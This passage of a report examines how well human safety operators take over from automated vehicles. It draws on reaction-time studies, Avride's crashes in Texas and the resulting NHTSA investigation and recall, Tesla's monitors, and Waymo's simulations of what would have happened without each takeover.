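Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, and suggested that drivers were coming to trust the system. The correlations were only 0.16 at Google and 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The mileage was each company's total, not each driver's, and a change in staff or routes could have caused the same rise.

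Figures from ordinary drivers apply only partly to operators. Zhang and colleagues warn that simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly but give the wrong takeover time in seconds. On that basis, operators should take over more slowly when using a phone and faster with practice. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, practice cut takeover time by one second, but participants were often repeating the same scenario. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, found that people who had switched control before and were familiar with automated vehicles were less likely to respond slowly to a takeover request.

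An operator should therefore do better than an ordinary driver at a rehearsed response, such as braking when an alarm sounds. There is less reason to expect an advantage when the problem is new, because the operator must first work out how to respond. None of these studies timed trained operators facing a new problem.

### Attention over a shift

Experiments are also much shorter than a working day. Mole and colleagues' trials lasted 15 seconds, and Eriksson and Stanton's participants waited at most 45 seconds between requests. Even the 30 minutes in Volvo's experiments is a small part of an operator's shift. Zhang and colleagues could not examine drowsiness or the length of automated driving because too many studies did not report them.

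California's reports come from real working days, but the published averages do not separate the first hour from the eighth. An average can also hide the lapses that matter most. If an operator responded in 0.8 seconds 99 times and in 10 seconds once, the average would be only about 0.9 seconds. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that accidents may come from extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. They add that studies tend to omit participants who never respond, which makes the averages look better than they should.

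Rest breaks protect operators against drowsiness but may not be enough to protect them against fatigue. The review by Liang and colleagues distinguishes drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can result from long passive monitoring in someone who is not sleepy. A company that looks only for drooping eyelids would miss an operator who is awake, bored and slow to grasp what the vehicle is doing. It is still unclear how quickly this fatigue develops in safety operators and how long a break must be to reverse it.

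### Interrupting an action with no visible reason

In nearly all these experiments, taking over is the correct response. The participant receives a request to take over, or a real hazard appears, and the researchers measure how well the participant deals with it. A driver who took over at every opportunity would do very well. Such experiments can measure how quickly drivers act, but not how well they distinguish a faulty manoeuvre from a strange but safe one.

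Selecting the data also removes needless takeovers. Zhang and colleagues included only responses to a request or a critical event. Mole and colleagues discarded the 2.5% of trials in which participants took control before the steering had failed. That was reasonable in a study of failures, but it removed the cases where people took over from a working system. Wang and Zhou set aside 2,581 clips showing lane changes, to study braking and steering without the movements a lane change requires. Some of those clips may show drivers interrupting a manoeuvre by the car, but most probably show drivers who simply wanted to change lanes.

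A few studies cover takeovers that the driver starts by choice. Ansar and Farooq recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in virtual reality, some after a request and some voluntary. People took an average of 2.63 seconds to respond to a request. Voluntary takeovers could not be timed in the same way, because nothing marks the moment when the driver begins to consider one. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* compares how people overtook a slower vehicle when driving manually and when they first had to switch off the automation. It is, by its own account, one of the first investigations of how well drivers control a car after a takeover they start themselves. The drivers in that study had their own plan, whereas an operator who interrupts the system's lane change must first work out the system's plan.

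*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes interviews with Tesla owners whose cars braked hard on empty roads. One said that the car had slowed from 80 to about 40 mph on a motorway in perfect weather, and that they then avoided the feature for about a month. Such experiences made drivers more likely to switch the automation off. This suggests that one unexplained action can make a person more willing to take over at the next, even if it is harmless. However, interviews cannot provide reaction times, and drivers may remember a frightening moment as worse than it was.

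An experiment on this kind of takeover would need a car that sometimes makes odd but safe manoeuvres and sometimes dangerous ones that begin the same way. Researchers could then count needless and missed takeovers, and compare trained operators with ordinary drivers. They would also need to record how each interrupted manoeuvre ended. Without such results, nobody can give a typical takeover time for an unexplained lane change, or the proportion of operators who would not have taken over from the Punggol shuttle.

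### An invented lane change

An example with invented numbers, which does not reconstruct the Punggol collision, can at least show why the timing of such a takeover matters. A car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. It makes a smooth lane change that moves it 3.2 metres sideways in 4 seconds. Halfway through, an operator takes over. At that moment, the front bumper is 15 metres, or 1.35 seconds, from a thin divider on the line between the two lanes.

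The car's sideways movement after *t* seconds follows the curve

*y* = 1.6 × (1 − cos(π*t*/4)),

which starts and ends gently. At 2 seconds, the centre of the car is exactly over the lane line, and the car is moving sideways at its fastest, 1.6 × π/4, or about 1.26 metres per second. To pass the divider on either side, the centre has to be at least half the car's width, 0.95 metres, away from the line.

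Suppose the operator steers back towards the original lane with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, about twice the peak of the lane change itself. The car takes 1.26/2, or 0.63 seconds, to stop moving the wrong way, and travels another 0.4 metres past the line in that time. Coming back 1.35 metres takes a further 1.16 seconds. The whole correction takes about 1.8 seconds, but the car hits the divider after 1.35 seconds.

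If the operator swerves sharply, at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops drifting after 0.31 seconds and needs another 0.76 seconds to get clear. The operator therefore succeeds in about 1.1 seconds, with less than 0.3 seconds to spare. An acceleration of at least about 2.9 metres per second squared is needed to get clear in time.

Finishing the lane change is much easier. If the car continues along its planned curve, it clears the line after about 0.8 seconds and passes roughly 45 centimetres from the divider. The worst choice is to straighten the car while deciding what to do. If the operator stops the sideways movement with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car ends up 0.4 metres past the line, still straddling it and heading for the divider.

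All these results depend on when the operator takes over. Each time in the table is how long the car needs to get clear of the line after the takeover.

| Takeover | Time to the divider | Steer back at 2 m/s² | Steer back at 4 m/s² | Finish the lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before the midpoint | 2.35 s | 0.6 s: clears | Never reaches the line: clears | 1.8 s: clears |
| At the midpoint | 1.35 s | 1.8 s: hits | 1.1 s: clears | 0.8 s: clears |
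| 0.5 s after the midpoint | 0.85 s | 2.0 s: hits | 1.2 s: hits | 0.3 s: clears |

One second before the midpoint, the operator can safely steer in either direction. Half a second after the midpoint, the car has moved 0.6 metres past the line and has less time left. Steering back would then require an acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a car's grip on a dry road, which leaves the operator only one safe direction.

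Given human reaction times, an operator is likely to take over at the midpoint of the lane change. The car moves only 12 centimetres sideways in the first half-second, which an operator could easily mistake for a small correction within the lane. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts that the operator will begin steering roughly two seconds after the lane change starts, when the car is about halfway across.

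The operator can also brake, though even a successful stop leaves the car across two lanes. To stop within 15 metres, the car has to slow at about 4.1 metres per second squared from the moment of the takeover, or at 6.5 if the operator waits another half-second.

The calculation makes the operator's task look easier than it is, because it ignores the angle of the car and assumes that steering takes full effect at once. The sideways force takes a moment to build up, which could use up the 0.3 seconds that the sharp swerve has to spare at the midpoint. Drivers also tend to misjudge their first steering movement when the car responds differently from the last time they drove it.

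Finishing the lane change is the best response only if the next lane is empty. If another car is there, the operator might have to swerve back or brake despite the divider. An operator who has just taken over because the lane change looked wrong is also inclined to undo it, and after the midpoint that gets harder with every tenth of a second.

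## Crashes in Texas with an operator aboard, 2025–2026

The Punggol officer interrupted a lane change that would probably have ended safely. In Texas, by contrast, Avride robotaxis have changed lanes into other vehicles, and the operators in the driver's seat did not stop them in time. Avride, which grew out of the self-driving project of the Russian internet company Yandex, has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since 3 December 2025.

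On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride's cars in Dallas and Austin. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), puts the fleet at about 200 vehicles and lists one alleged minor injury. In every crash, the system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat.

### The system's errors

NHTSA's investigators watched video of each crash. They saw cars change lanes into nearby vehicles or into their path, and fail to slow for vehicles that were stopped, moving slowly or entering the lane ahead. Some cars hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. The agency wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

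Companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, and the website Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. Avride wrote the descriptions of its own crashes, and in at least nine of the 16 it describes another driver moving into the car's path. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14509* (2026), for example, an SUV driver ignored a stop sign. At least three crashes happened while the Avride car was changing lanes. In two others the car hit a stationary object, and in *Report 31101-14070* (2026) it ran into a pickup truck that had braked for a bus.

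NHTSA nevertheless counts failing to avoid vehicles that enter the lane as a possible fault of the system. A careful driver can often avoid hitting someone who ignores a stop sign, and an operator is there partly to do the same.

### A lane change with a van alongside

In December 2025, an Avride car in Dallas was travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) in the right lane when it came up to a parked pickup truck. According to *Report 31101-13616* (2026), the car began to move left and hit the side of a van in the next lane. Moving left to get around the truck made sense, so the operator had no reason to object to the lane change itself. The operator had to realise that the system had not allowed for the van, but might reasonably have expected the car to wait until the van had passed.

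The invented lane change described earlier gives an idea of the time available. With lanes 3.2 metres wide and two vehicles 1.9 metres wide, each in the middle of its lane, the gap between them is 1.3 metres. A car on that curve closes the gap when

1.6 × (1 − cos(π*t*/4)) = 1.3,

which is about 1.8 seconds after it starts to move sideways. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts that a supervising driver will begin to steer after 1.8 to 2.2 seconds, by which time the vehicles are already touching. An operator who had noticed the van and was watching for the first sideways movement could react sooner.

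Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the slowest crashes. In *Report 31101-14150* (2026), a car moving at 2 mph in heavy traffic changed lanes into a pickup truck that was passing it. A car at that speed can stop within about 8 centimetres under firm braking. The operator may have looked away, misjudged the gap or expected the car to give way. If the car had slowed to 2 mph, the operator may also have been braking already.

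### Objects on the far side of the car

In two more of the December crashes in Dallas, the cars hit objects in plain view. *Report 31101-13621* (2026) describes a car scraping a stationary dumpster at 17 mph, and *Report 31101-13612* (2026) describes one hitting the open door of a parked pickup truck at 14 mph. Both cars made contact on their right side, where gaps are harder to judge because the driver's seat in American cars is on the left.

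The operators also had reason to expect the car to steer around such objects, as some attentive drivers in Volvo's experiments expected their cars to do. A slight turn of the wheel would probably have been enough to avoid a collision, but only if the operator had decided in time that the system was leaving too little room.

The only alleged injury was from the collision with the truck door. In January 2026, the other party's insurer told Avride of an injury but supplied no documents. Avride had heard nothing further by 8 May, and it then amended its report to show only property damage.

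NHTSA's selection of 16 crashes leaves out a January collision in Dallas, in which a driver ran a stop sign and hit an Avride car travelling at 25 mph. *Report 31101-13952* (2026) lists a minor injury that needed hospital treatment, but NHTSA may have concluded that the system could not have avoided the collision.

### Whether the operators tried to intervene

Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, written for the Dallas broadcaster KERA, that only one of the 16 descriptions mentions an operator trying to intervene. The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* states that only one operator tried. The descriptions do not support that claim, because they mostly cover the vehicles' movements and include an attempted takeover only if Avride chose to mention it.

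Avride reported two similar crashes in Austin differently. In March 2026, an SUV pulled out of a parking lot and hit the right side of an Avride car travelling at 22 mph. Avride's description in *Report 31101-14286* (2026) does not mention the operator. In June, another SUV hit an Avride car travelling at 21 mph in much the same way, and Avride wrote in *Report 31101-15501* (2026) that the safety driver had tried to avoid it but could not. The operator in March may have done nothing, or may have braked just as hard. By June, NHTSA was investigating, which gave Avride more reason to record what its operators did.

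The reports also list whether the system was engaged, but this does not establish who was driving at impact. Two crashes marked as engaged happened after the operator had taken over. In *Report 31101-14142* (2026), a car had stopped at a crosswalk in Austin because traffic blocked the junction. The operator took control, reversed to let pedestrians cross, and hit the car behind at 1 mph. In *Report 31101-14203* (2026), a car in Dallas hesitated during a left turn because an SUV was approaching. The operator took over, stopped, and reversed into a Jeep that had followed the car into the junction.

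Neither crash is among NHTSA's 16, which were chosen because they concern the system's competence. That criterion excludes crashes caused by a takeover. These two did little damage, but any assessment of how much operators add to safety should include them.

### Avride's reply and the recall

Avride told The Autopian, for its article *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*, that a trained operator was supervising the car in every incident. The company said that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users set off many of the incidents. It also said that it had made technical or operational changes after each incident and was having fewer incidents per mile, but it gave no mileage. It would not say whether the operators could have prevented the crashes.

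Avride partly answered this in August, when it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the system could veer or change lanes with little warning, leaving the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". This explanation is plausible for the collision with the van but less so for the one at 2 mph. It does not cover the crashes involving the dumpster and the truck door, because the recall concerns sideways movements towards vehicles in the next lane.

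Avride attributed the problem to inaccurate manoeuvres that the system carried out "with high confidence". This makes the operator's task harder, because a car that moves over without hesitating shows no sign of a mistake. Avride said that using the indicator did not solve this. An operator who sees the indicator flash knows that the car is about to change lanes, but not whether it has accounted for the van.

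Between 5 January and 26 March 2026, Avride released three software updates that restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the system predicted a conflict. The whole fleet had them by 27 April. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision during such a manoeuvre, and Avride aimed to install it in every car by the end of August.

A warning should help, because drivers take over faster when prompted. It will be most useful if it can detect vehicles that the lane-change software misses, since a system that detected the van in time to warn the operator should not have started the lane change. Avride did not say in the recall report whether the warning and the lane-change software work independently.

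The earlier updates may not have fully solved the problem either. In April, a car in Austin moved left to pass a stopped work truck and hit a pickup in the next lane at 11 mph, almost a repeat of the December collision with the van. *Report 31101-14818* (2026) lists the car's software version as RC-03-27. Avride seems to number its versions by date, and the last of the three updates was RC-03-26, so the car was probably running a newer version than the one meant to complete the fix.

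The investigation still appears to be open. In early December 2026, the August recall was the latest event listed in *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in The Machine Record's online register of incidents.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reported a fleet of about a dozen Model Y cars. In an ordinary Model Y, someone in that seat cannot reach the pedals and can steer only by leaning across to the wheel. A stop button, if the monitors had one, would have let them halt the car but not steer it around an obstacle. Because the monitors lacked full use of the controls, they do not meet AVSC's definition of an operator.

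By May 2026, Tesla had reported 15 incidents in Austin, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*. The company had fewer than 40 cars there, most with monitors. In the latest incident, a car left its lane in a construction zone and hit a fixed object at 9 mph. Tesla had removed the descriptions from the public versions of its reports, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene or had the means to.

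Tesla later filed four more crash reports. One of them is in a separate category for collisions involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. A count of Tesla's crashes can therefore mix cars supervised from the passenger seat, cars with no supervisor inside, and cars controlled by a remote worker. Comparing the total with Avride's 16 would not show whose operators perform better, especially without the mileage for each arrangement.

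A person aboard Tesla's newer Cybercab can do even less to intervene. The car has no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). Federal officials opened an investigation into these cars in September 2026.

### Why "one in sixteen" is not a success rate

Avride's operators attempted to intervene in one of 16 reported crashes, but this figure can understate their effectiveness because of a selection effect. Under the federal reporting order, NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. If an operator takes over and avoids an impact, there is no crash to report. The reports therefore include crashes in which the operator's takeover failed or the operator didn't take over, but almost no successful takeovers.

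Two invented fleets show how much it can hide.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 16 | 150 |
| Operator does not try to take over | 15 | 15 |
| Operator tries and fails | 1 | 1 |
| Operator tries and succeeds | 0 | 134 |
| Crashes reported | 16 | 16 |

Both fleets report 16 crashes, one of them with an attempted takeover. Fleet A's operators prevented nothing, while Fleet B's prevented 89% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. In general, if operators try to take over in a proportion *a* of dangerous situations and succeed in a proportion *s* of those attempts, the share of reported crashes with an attempt is

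*a*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *as*).

For any given *a* between 0 and 1, this share falls as *s* rises. If operators became better at avoiding collisions, a smaller share of the crash reports would record an attempt to avoid one.

National figures have the same gap. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an NHTSA presentation (Espeland, 2026), analysed reported crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the driving automation had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Its yearly percentages imply that roughly 270 cars and other light vehicles with an operator aboard crashed with the automation still on, and roughly 90 crashed after someone had deliberately switched it off.

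Espeland also counted sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction. With an operator aboard and the system on, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 1 of 30 cases. After a deliberate disengagement, it did so in 8 of 24. Operators often take over because a collision already looks likely, and the count omits takeovers that prevented one, so the difference doesn't show that takeovers cause collisions. Espeland states that the figures are descriptive and support no claims about safety.

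The single case with the system on is just as hard to interpret. Earlier test vehicles may seldom have steered toward a neighbouring vehicle, or they may have done so quite often and their operators prevented the collisions. Avride's cars had at least three such collisions between December 2025 and February 2026.

Calculating a success rate for operator takeovers would require records of those that ended without a crash. Avride examined its disengagement data and near-miss records before the recall, but the recall report includes no figures from them. Even a complete log would include some unnecessary takeovers, which Waymo's engineers identify by simulation.

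## How Waymo simulates what would have happened without a takeover

After an operator takes over from a Waymo test car, the company's engineers can rerun the driving software from that moment to see what the car would have done alone. In 2018, Waymo used such a simulation to argue that its system would have avoided a collision in which a test driver injured a motorcyclist. It published the method two years later, with results from 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. LTA also used a simulation to examine what the car would have done without a takeover in the January collision in Punggol.

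### Mountain View, 19 October 2018

At 7.16 am, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph (34 km/h) in the middle of three lanes on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the minivan's left began to move into the middle lane to get round it. The test driver took control and started to change into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just entered that lane from behind the minivan to overtake it, and they collided at the minivan's right rear corner. The rider reported injuries and went to hospital.

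The motorcycle was gaining on the minivan by only about 3 metres a second, so two seconds before the collision it was about 6 metres further back and may still have been directly behind the minivan. If the test driver checked the right-hand mirror then, the lane could have looked empty.

Waymo reported the collision on the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, a form the company fills in itself. It wrote that the driver had taken over "out of an abundance of caution" and ticked the box for conventional mode, presumably because a human was driving at the moment of impact. Avride's reports list the system as engaged in two collisions that also followed a takeover, so the recorded mode is a poor way to find such cases.

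In *The very human challenge of safe driving*, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that the test driver had reacted quickly to what he thought would be a collision and had not seen the motorcyclist. Krafcik said the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the simulation, the system slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

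This is plausible, because a minivan at 21 mph can stop in about 7 metres under firm braking, and staying in its lane would have kept it out of the motorcyclist's way. But the test driver could also have taken over, braked and stayed in lane, so the collision is stronger evidence against swerving into a lane that may not be clear than against taking over.

TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that nobody else could check the claim because Waymo had released no data about the incident. Matt Posky thought Waymo might be right, but wrote in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that technology companies are reluctant to admit gaps in their products.

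Waymo had a particular reason to defend its system that autumn. Days after the collision, it became the first company allowed to test cars without a driver on California's public roads, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology. Waymo runs a simulation after every disengagement, according to the same report, so it did not run this one specifically to defend itself, but it chose to publicise the result.

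Outsiders would need to know how Waymo simulated the motorcyclist and the driver of the merging car to check the claim. The motorcyclist's recorded path ends in a collision that does not happen in the simulation, so the engineers must have assumed how the rider would have continued. The driver of the merging car was moving towards a lane the minivan was leaving, and might have acted differently if the minivan had stayed. Krafcik's post also doesn't give the direction of the minivan's slight move within its lane. A move to the right, away from the merging car, would have brought the minivan closer to the motorcycle.

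### Rerunning the software

Schwall and colleagues described the general method in 2020. The simulation begins just before the takeover. Engineers enter the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and give the driving software the sensor data recorded on the road. The software then steers and brakes a simulated car for a few seconds. Because everything up to the takeover happened on the road, the starting point is more realistic than a scenario written from scratch.

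In the simulations, the engineers used the software version the car was running at the time. Waymo also runs newer versions on old takeovers to check whether an update has fixed a problem. But Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve its later software, so a newer version would have made that year's cars look safer than they were.

The recorded sensor data may not match the simulated car's view, because the sensors recorded the road from wherever the operator drove. If the operator swerved into the next lane, the cameras and lidar recorded the view from that lane, while the simulated car stays in the original one. A vehicle hidden from one position may be visible from the other. The mismatch starts small and grows as the two paths separate, which is one reason to simulate only a few seconds.

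### Replacing the recorded traffic

The engineers then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user. An overlap suggests a collision but doesn't prove there would have been one, because the other person was reacting to what the operator did. When there is an overlap, the engineers replace that person's recorded movements after the takeover with a road-user model's prediction of how the person would have responded to the simulated car.

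The earlier example of the cautious car that slows for a pedestrian shows how much this step can change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this car and the one behind it both travel at 40 km/h, 15 metres apart. The operator takes over and keeps going, but in the simulation the software slows the front car at 2 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds, the gap to the recorded position of the car behind has shrunk by *t*² metres, so it closes completely after about 3.9 seconds. The replay ends in a rear-end collision at a closing speed of 28 km/h.

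A road-user model simulates how the driver behind responds. If that driver begins to brake after 1.5 seconds, at 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 4.5 metres and the cars do not touch. If the driver takes *τ* seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 2*τ*² metres, so responding within about 2.7 seconds avoids a collision. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes three seconds to respond hits the car in front at about 12 km/h.

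In Waymo's models, people respond when a situation departs from what they expected, such as when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. After a response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves, within the limits of what humans and vehicles can do. Waymo has separate models for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different events, such as a vehicle braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. The models are proprietary, and Waymo calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

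In the published results, each model gives a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this for transparency and simplicity, and suggest that assigning probabilities to a range of responses could improve the models. In the example above, a fixed response time of 1.5 seconds never produces a collision, but if one driver in 100 takes three seconds, 1,000 such situations would lead to about ten collisions.

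The engineers use the models only when the recorded paths overlap, so this step can remove a collision from the results but cannot add one. Suppose an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across the cautious car's path, and keeps waiting as the operator takes over and drives on. In the simulation, the car slows instead, but the recorded driver still waits, so the paths don't overlap. On the road, that driver might have taken the slowing as a signal to turn.

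Sometimes the engineers have to decide whether the other person would have responded at all. Late one night, a vehicle approached a Waymo car head-on in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver, who appeared to be heavily impaired or tired, would have stayed on the same path. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might not have produced this collision, which was one of the year's most serious simulated collisions.

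### Grading the contact

If the vehicles still touch in the simulation, the engineers use the object hit, the speed and the angle to estimate the risk of injury. They rate severity using ISO 26262, an international standard for safety in vehicle electronics, whose classes run from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. Schwall and colleagues split S1 by whether an airbag would inflate in any vehicle, and they assume a frontal airbag would inflate if the vehicle's speed changed by at least 10 mph.

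The grade covers only the initial impact. A car pushed into another lane might be hit again, but the movements of damaged vehicles and shaken drivers are hard to predict. In 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles on similar roads, and 95% of the fatal ones, there was either no later impact or none more severe than the first. Leaving out later impacts therefore probably has little effect on the totals, though it could matter in a single case.

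### Results for 2019

The results cover the supervised miles of 2019 and 65,000 miles driven without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, one of them in driverless service. In another 27 cases, an operator took over and there was no contact, but the simulation without the takeover ended in contact.

Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been moderately worse without it, according to the simulations. Schwall and colleagues count these two by their simulated outcomes, so their totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

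| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, usually with a crossing or turning vehicle | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Collision types differ in how much an operator can do about them. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, which was often standing still. An operator waiting at a red light can rarely get out of the way. Angled collisions mostly began with another driver failing to give way, which an operator can see coming and brake for. All but one of the angled collisions either occurred only in simulation or were milder in reality than in simulation.

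Eight contacts were serious enough to set off an airbag, and five of them were simulated. In one simulation, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the impact. The most severe contact, in which a driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, came close to severity level S2, but no contact reached that level.

Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. The system's own manoeuvres also played a part in some. In four simulations, the car turned right, with its indicator on, into the path of a driver who was trying to pass it on that side. The operator had taken over in each of the real events. In two other simulations, the car moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane, although one of those vehicles was going more than 30 mph over the speed limit.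 Avride's operators in Texas faced much the same problem.

### What the operators contributed

Waymo's simulations estimate how many takeovers prevented a collision, a figure that crash reports from Texas leave out. Operators were aboard for 19 of the 20 real contacts. If the simulations are right, there would have been 46 such contacts had the operators never taken over, so takeovers prevented 27 of them (59%), or one for every 226,000 miles.

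By contrast, Schwall and colleagues identify a takeover in only two of the 19 real contacts, a share almost as low as in Avride's crash reports. These figures illustrate the selection effect described earlier.

The 59% may be too favourable, because the paper does not separately count contacts that a takeover caused. In the 2018 Mountain View collision, the simulated outcome was better than the real one. Any similar collision in 2019 would have to be subtracted from the operators' 27 successes, and would be easy to miss if Waymo classified it as manual driving, as it did with the Mountain View collision.

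Schwall and colleagues warn against treating Waymo's operators as typical drivers. The company chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators did not have to steer or navigate while the system was driving, so they could give their full attention to the road. Operators with less training or supervision might have prevented fewer contacts.

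### Why 99.9% does not mean useless

The simulations showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, but this figure includes every routine switch to manual driving. If the 29 simulated contacts make up less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues write that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety, but they don't give a number.

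The share of safety takeovers that prevented or softened a contact depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose there were 29,000 disengagements. If one in 100 was for safety, operators took over for safety 290 times, and a tenth of those takeovers prevented or softened a contact. If one in 1,000 was for safety, there were only 29 such takeovers, and all of them prevented or softened a contact.

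Most of these takeovers would be justified even if only one in ten prevented a collision. By the inequality given earlier, taking over lowers the risk as long as it causes a collision less than one time in ten.

A takeover can also be useful when no contact would have occurred without it. For example, an operator might stop the car from running a red light at an empty junction, or give a cyclist more room and prevent a frightening near miss. Waymo also looks for near-collisions in its simulations, but the published total includes only contacts.

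### Needless takeovers in a Munich field test

A smaller trial comes closer to measuring how many takeovers are unnecessary. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Volkswagen van that the Technical University of Munich equipped with open-source driving software. In September 2025, it made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with a safety driver aboard. The van had 30 disengagements in 236 km, not counting planned switches to manual driving.

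An expert reviewed the recordings and sorted the disengagements into five categories. Some prevented a likely accident, some prevented a traffic violation, and some freed a stuck van, for example one behind parked vehicles. "Precautionary" takeovers interrupted a real error from which the system would probably have recovered. The expert classed a takeover as a false positive if the system had been driving safely and legally throughout.

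Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. In five of these, the safety driver took over as the van approached an object it had already detected, and the sixth happened at the stop line of a traffic light. The driver couldn't see whether the system had detected the object. Seegert and colleagues suggest showing the driver how confident the system is, which might have made some of the takeovers unnecessary.

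The January takeover in Punggol would probably count as precautionary under this scheme, because the shuttle made a detection error but would likely have finished the lane change safely. In Waymo's results, it would be one of the 99.9%. The separate category is useful because engineers still have an error to fix, even if the operator did not need to intervene.

The trial also shows why safety drivers are wary of odd steering. Twice, the connection between the software and the van failed during a steering manoeuvre, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

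The Munich figure of 20% needless takeovers is not comparable with Waymo's 99.9%, because Waymo's figure includes routine disengagements and ignores traffic violations. The Munich van was also far less reliable than a Waymo car, with a disengagement about every 8 km. As a system improves, fewer takeovers are needed, so needless ones make up a larger share even if operators' judgement stays the same. An expert classified the Munich takeovers by reading the logs, without simulating each case, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

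### How far to trust one result

Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive". Some of the simulated contacts might never have happened, because the other person might have reacted better than the model predicted. Some takeovers that appear to have made no difference may have prevented a collision with someone who was distracted. They add that better models could change the simulated outcomes of the same events.

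Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out in a total of 29, but not in a single case such as Mountain View. The total comes from 6.1 million miles, which is too few to estimate how often severe collisions would occur. It also reflects Waymo's 2019 software around Phoenix, and the company has changed its system greatly since then.

### Better models of human drivers

Waymo has since replaced the typical response time with one that depends on the situation. Waymo (2022) measures response time from the moment a driver first has reason to be surprised. If the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, the driver is surprised and responds quickly. If a conflict develops slowly, the driver takes longer to recognise it.

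The company built this into a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It stands in for a human at the wheel of the automated car, to show whether a careful person would have avoided the same collision. The standard is demanding because NIEON is always attentive, and Waymo acknowledges that no such human driver exists.

Waymo has mainly used reference drivers on crashes between human drivers. In Waymo's *Replaying real life*, its system replaced a human driver in reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error, it avoided 82% of the simulated crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with the NIEON reference driver in reconstructed fatal collisions. The system prevented 12 collisions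 in the 16 conflicts that the simulated vehicles entered, and NIEON prevented 10. That difference is small, but the system also reduced the risk of serious injury more than NIEON did in every case.

These reconstructions start from weaker evidence than simulations of a takeover do. They rely on police reports, which contain skid marks and witness statements, while a test car records its surroundings many times a second. Waymo cautioned that a single simulation based on police data may give variable results.

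NIEON mainly predicts when a driver will respond. In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor, ReD (short for Reference Driver), that also predicts what the driver will do (*Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance*, Waymo, 2026). ReD is based on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology.

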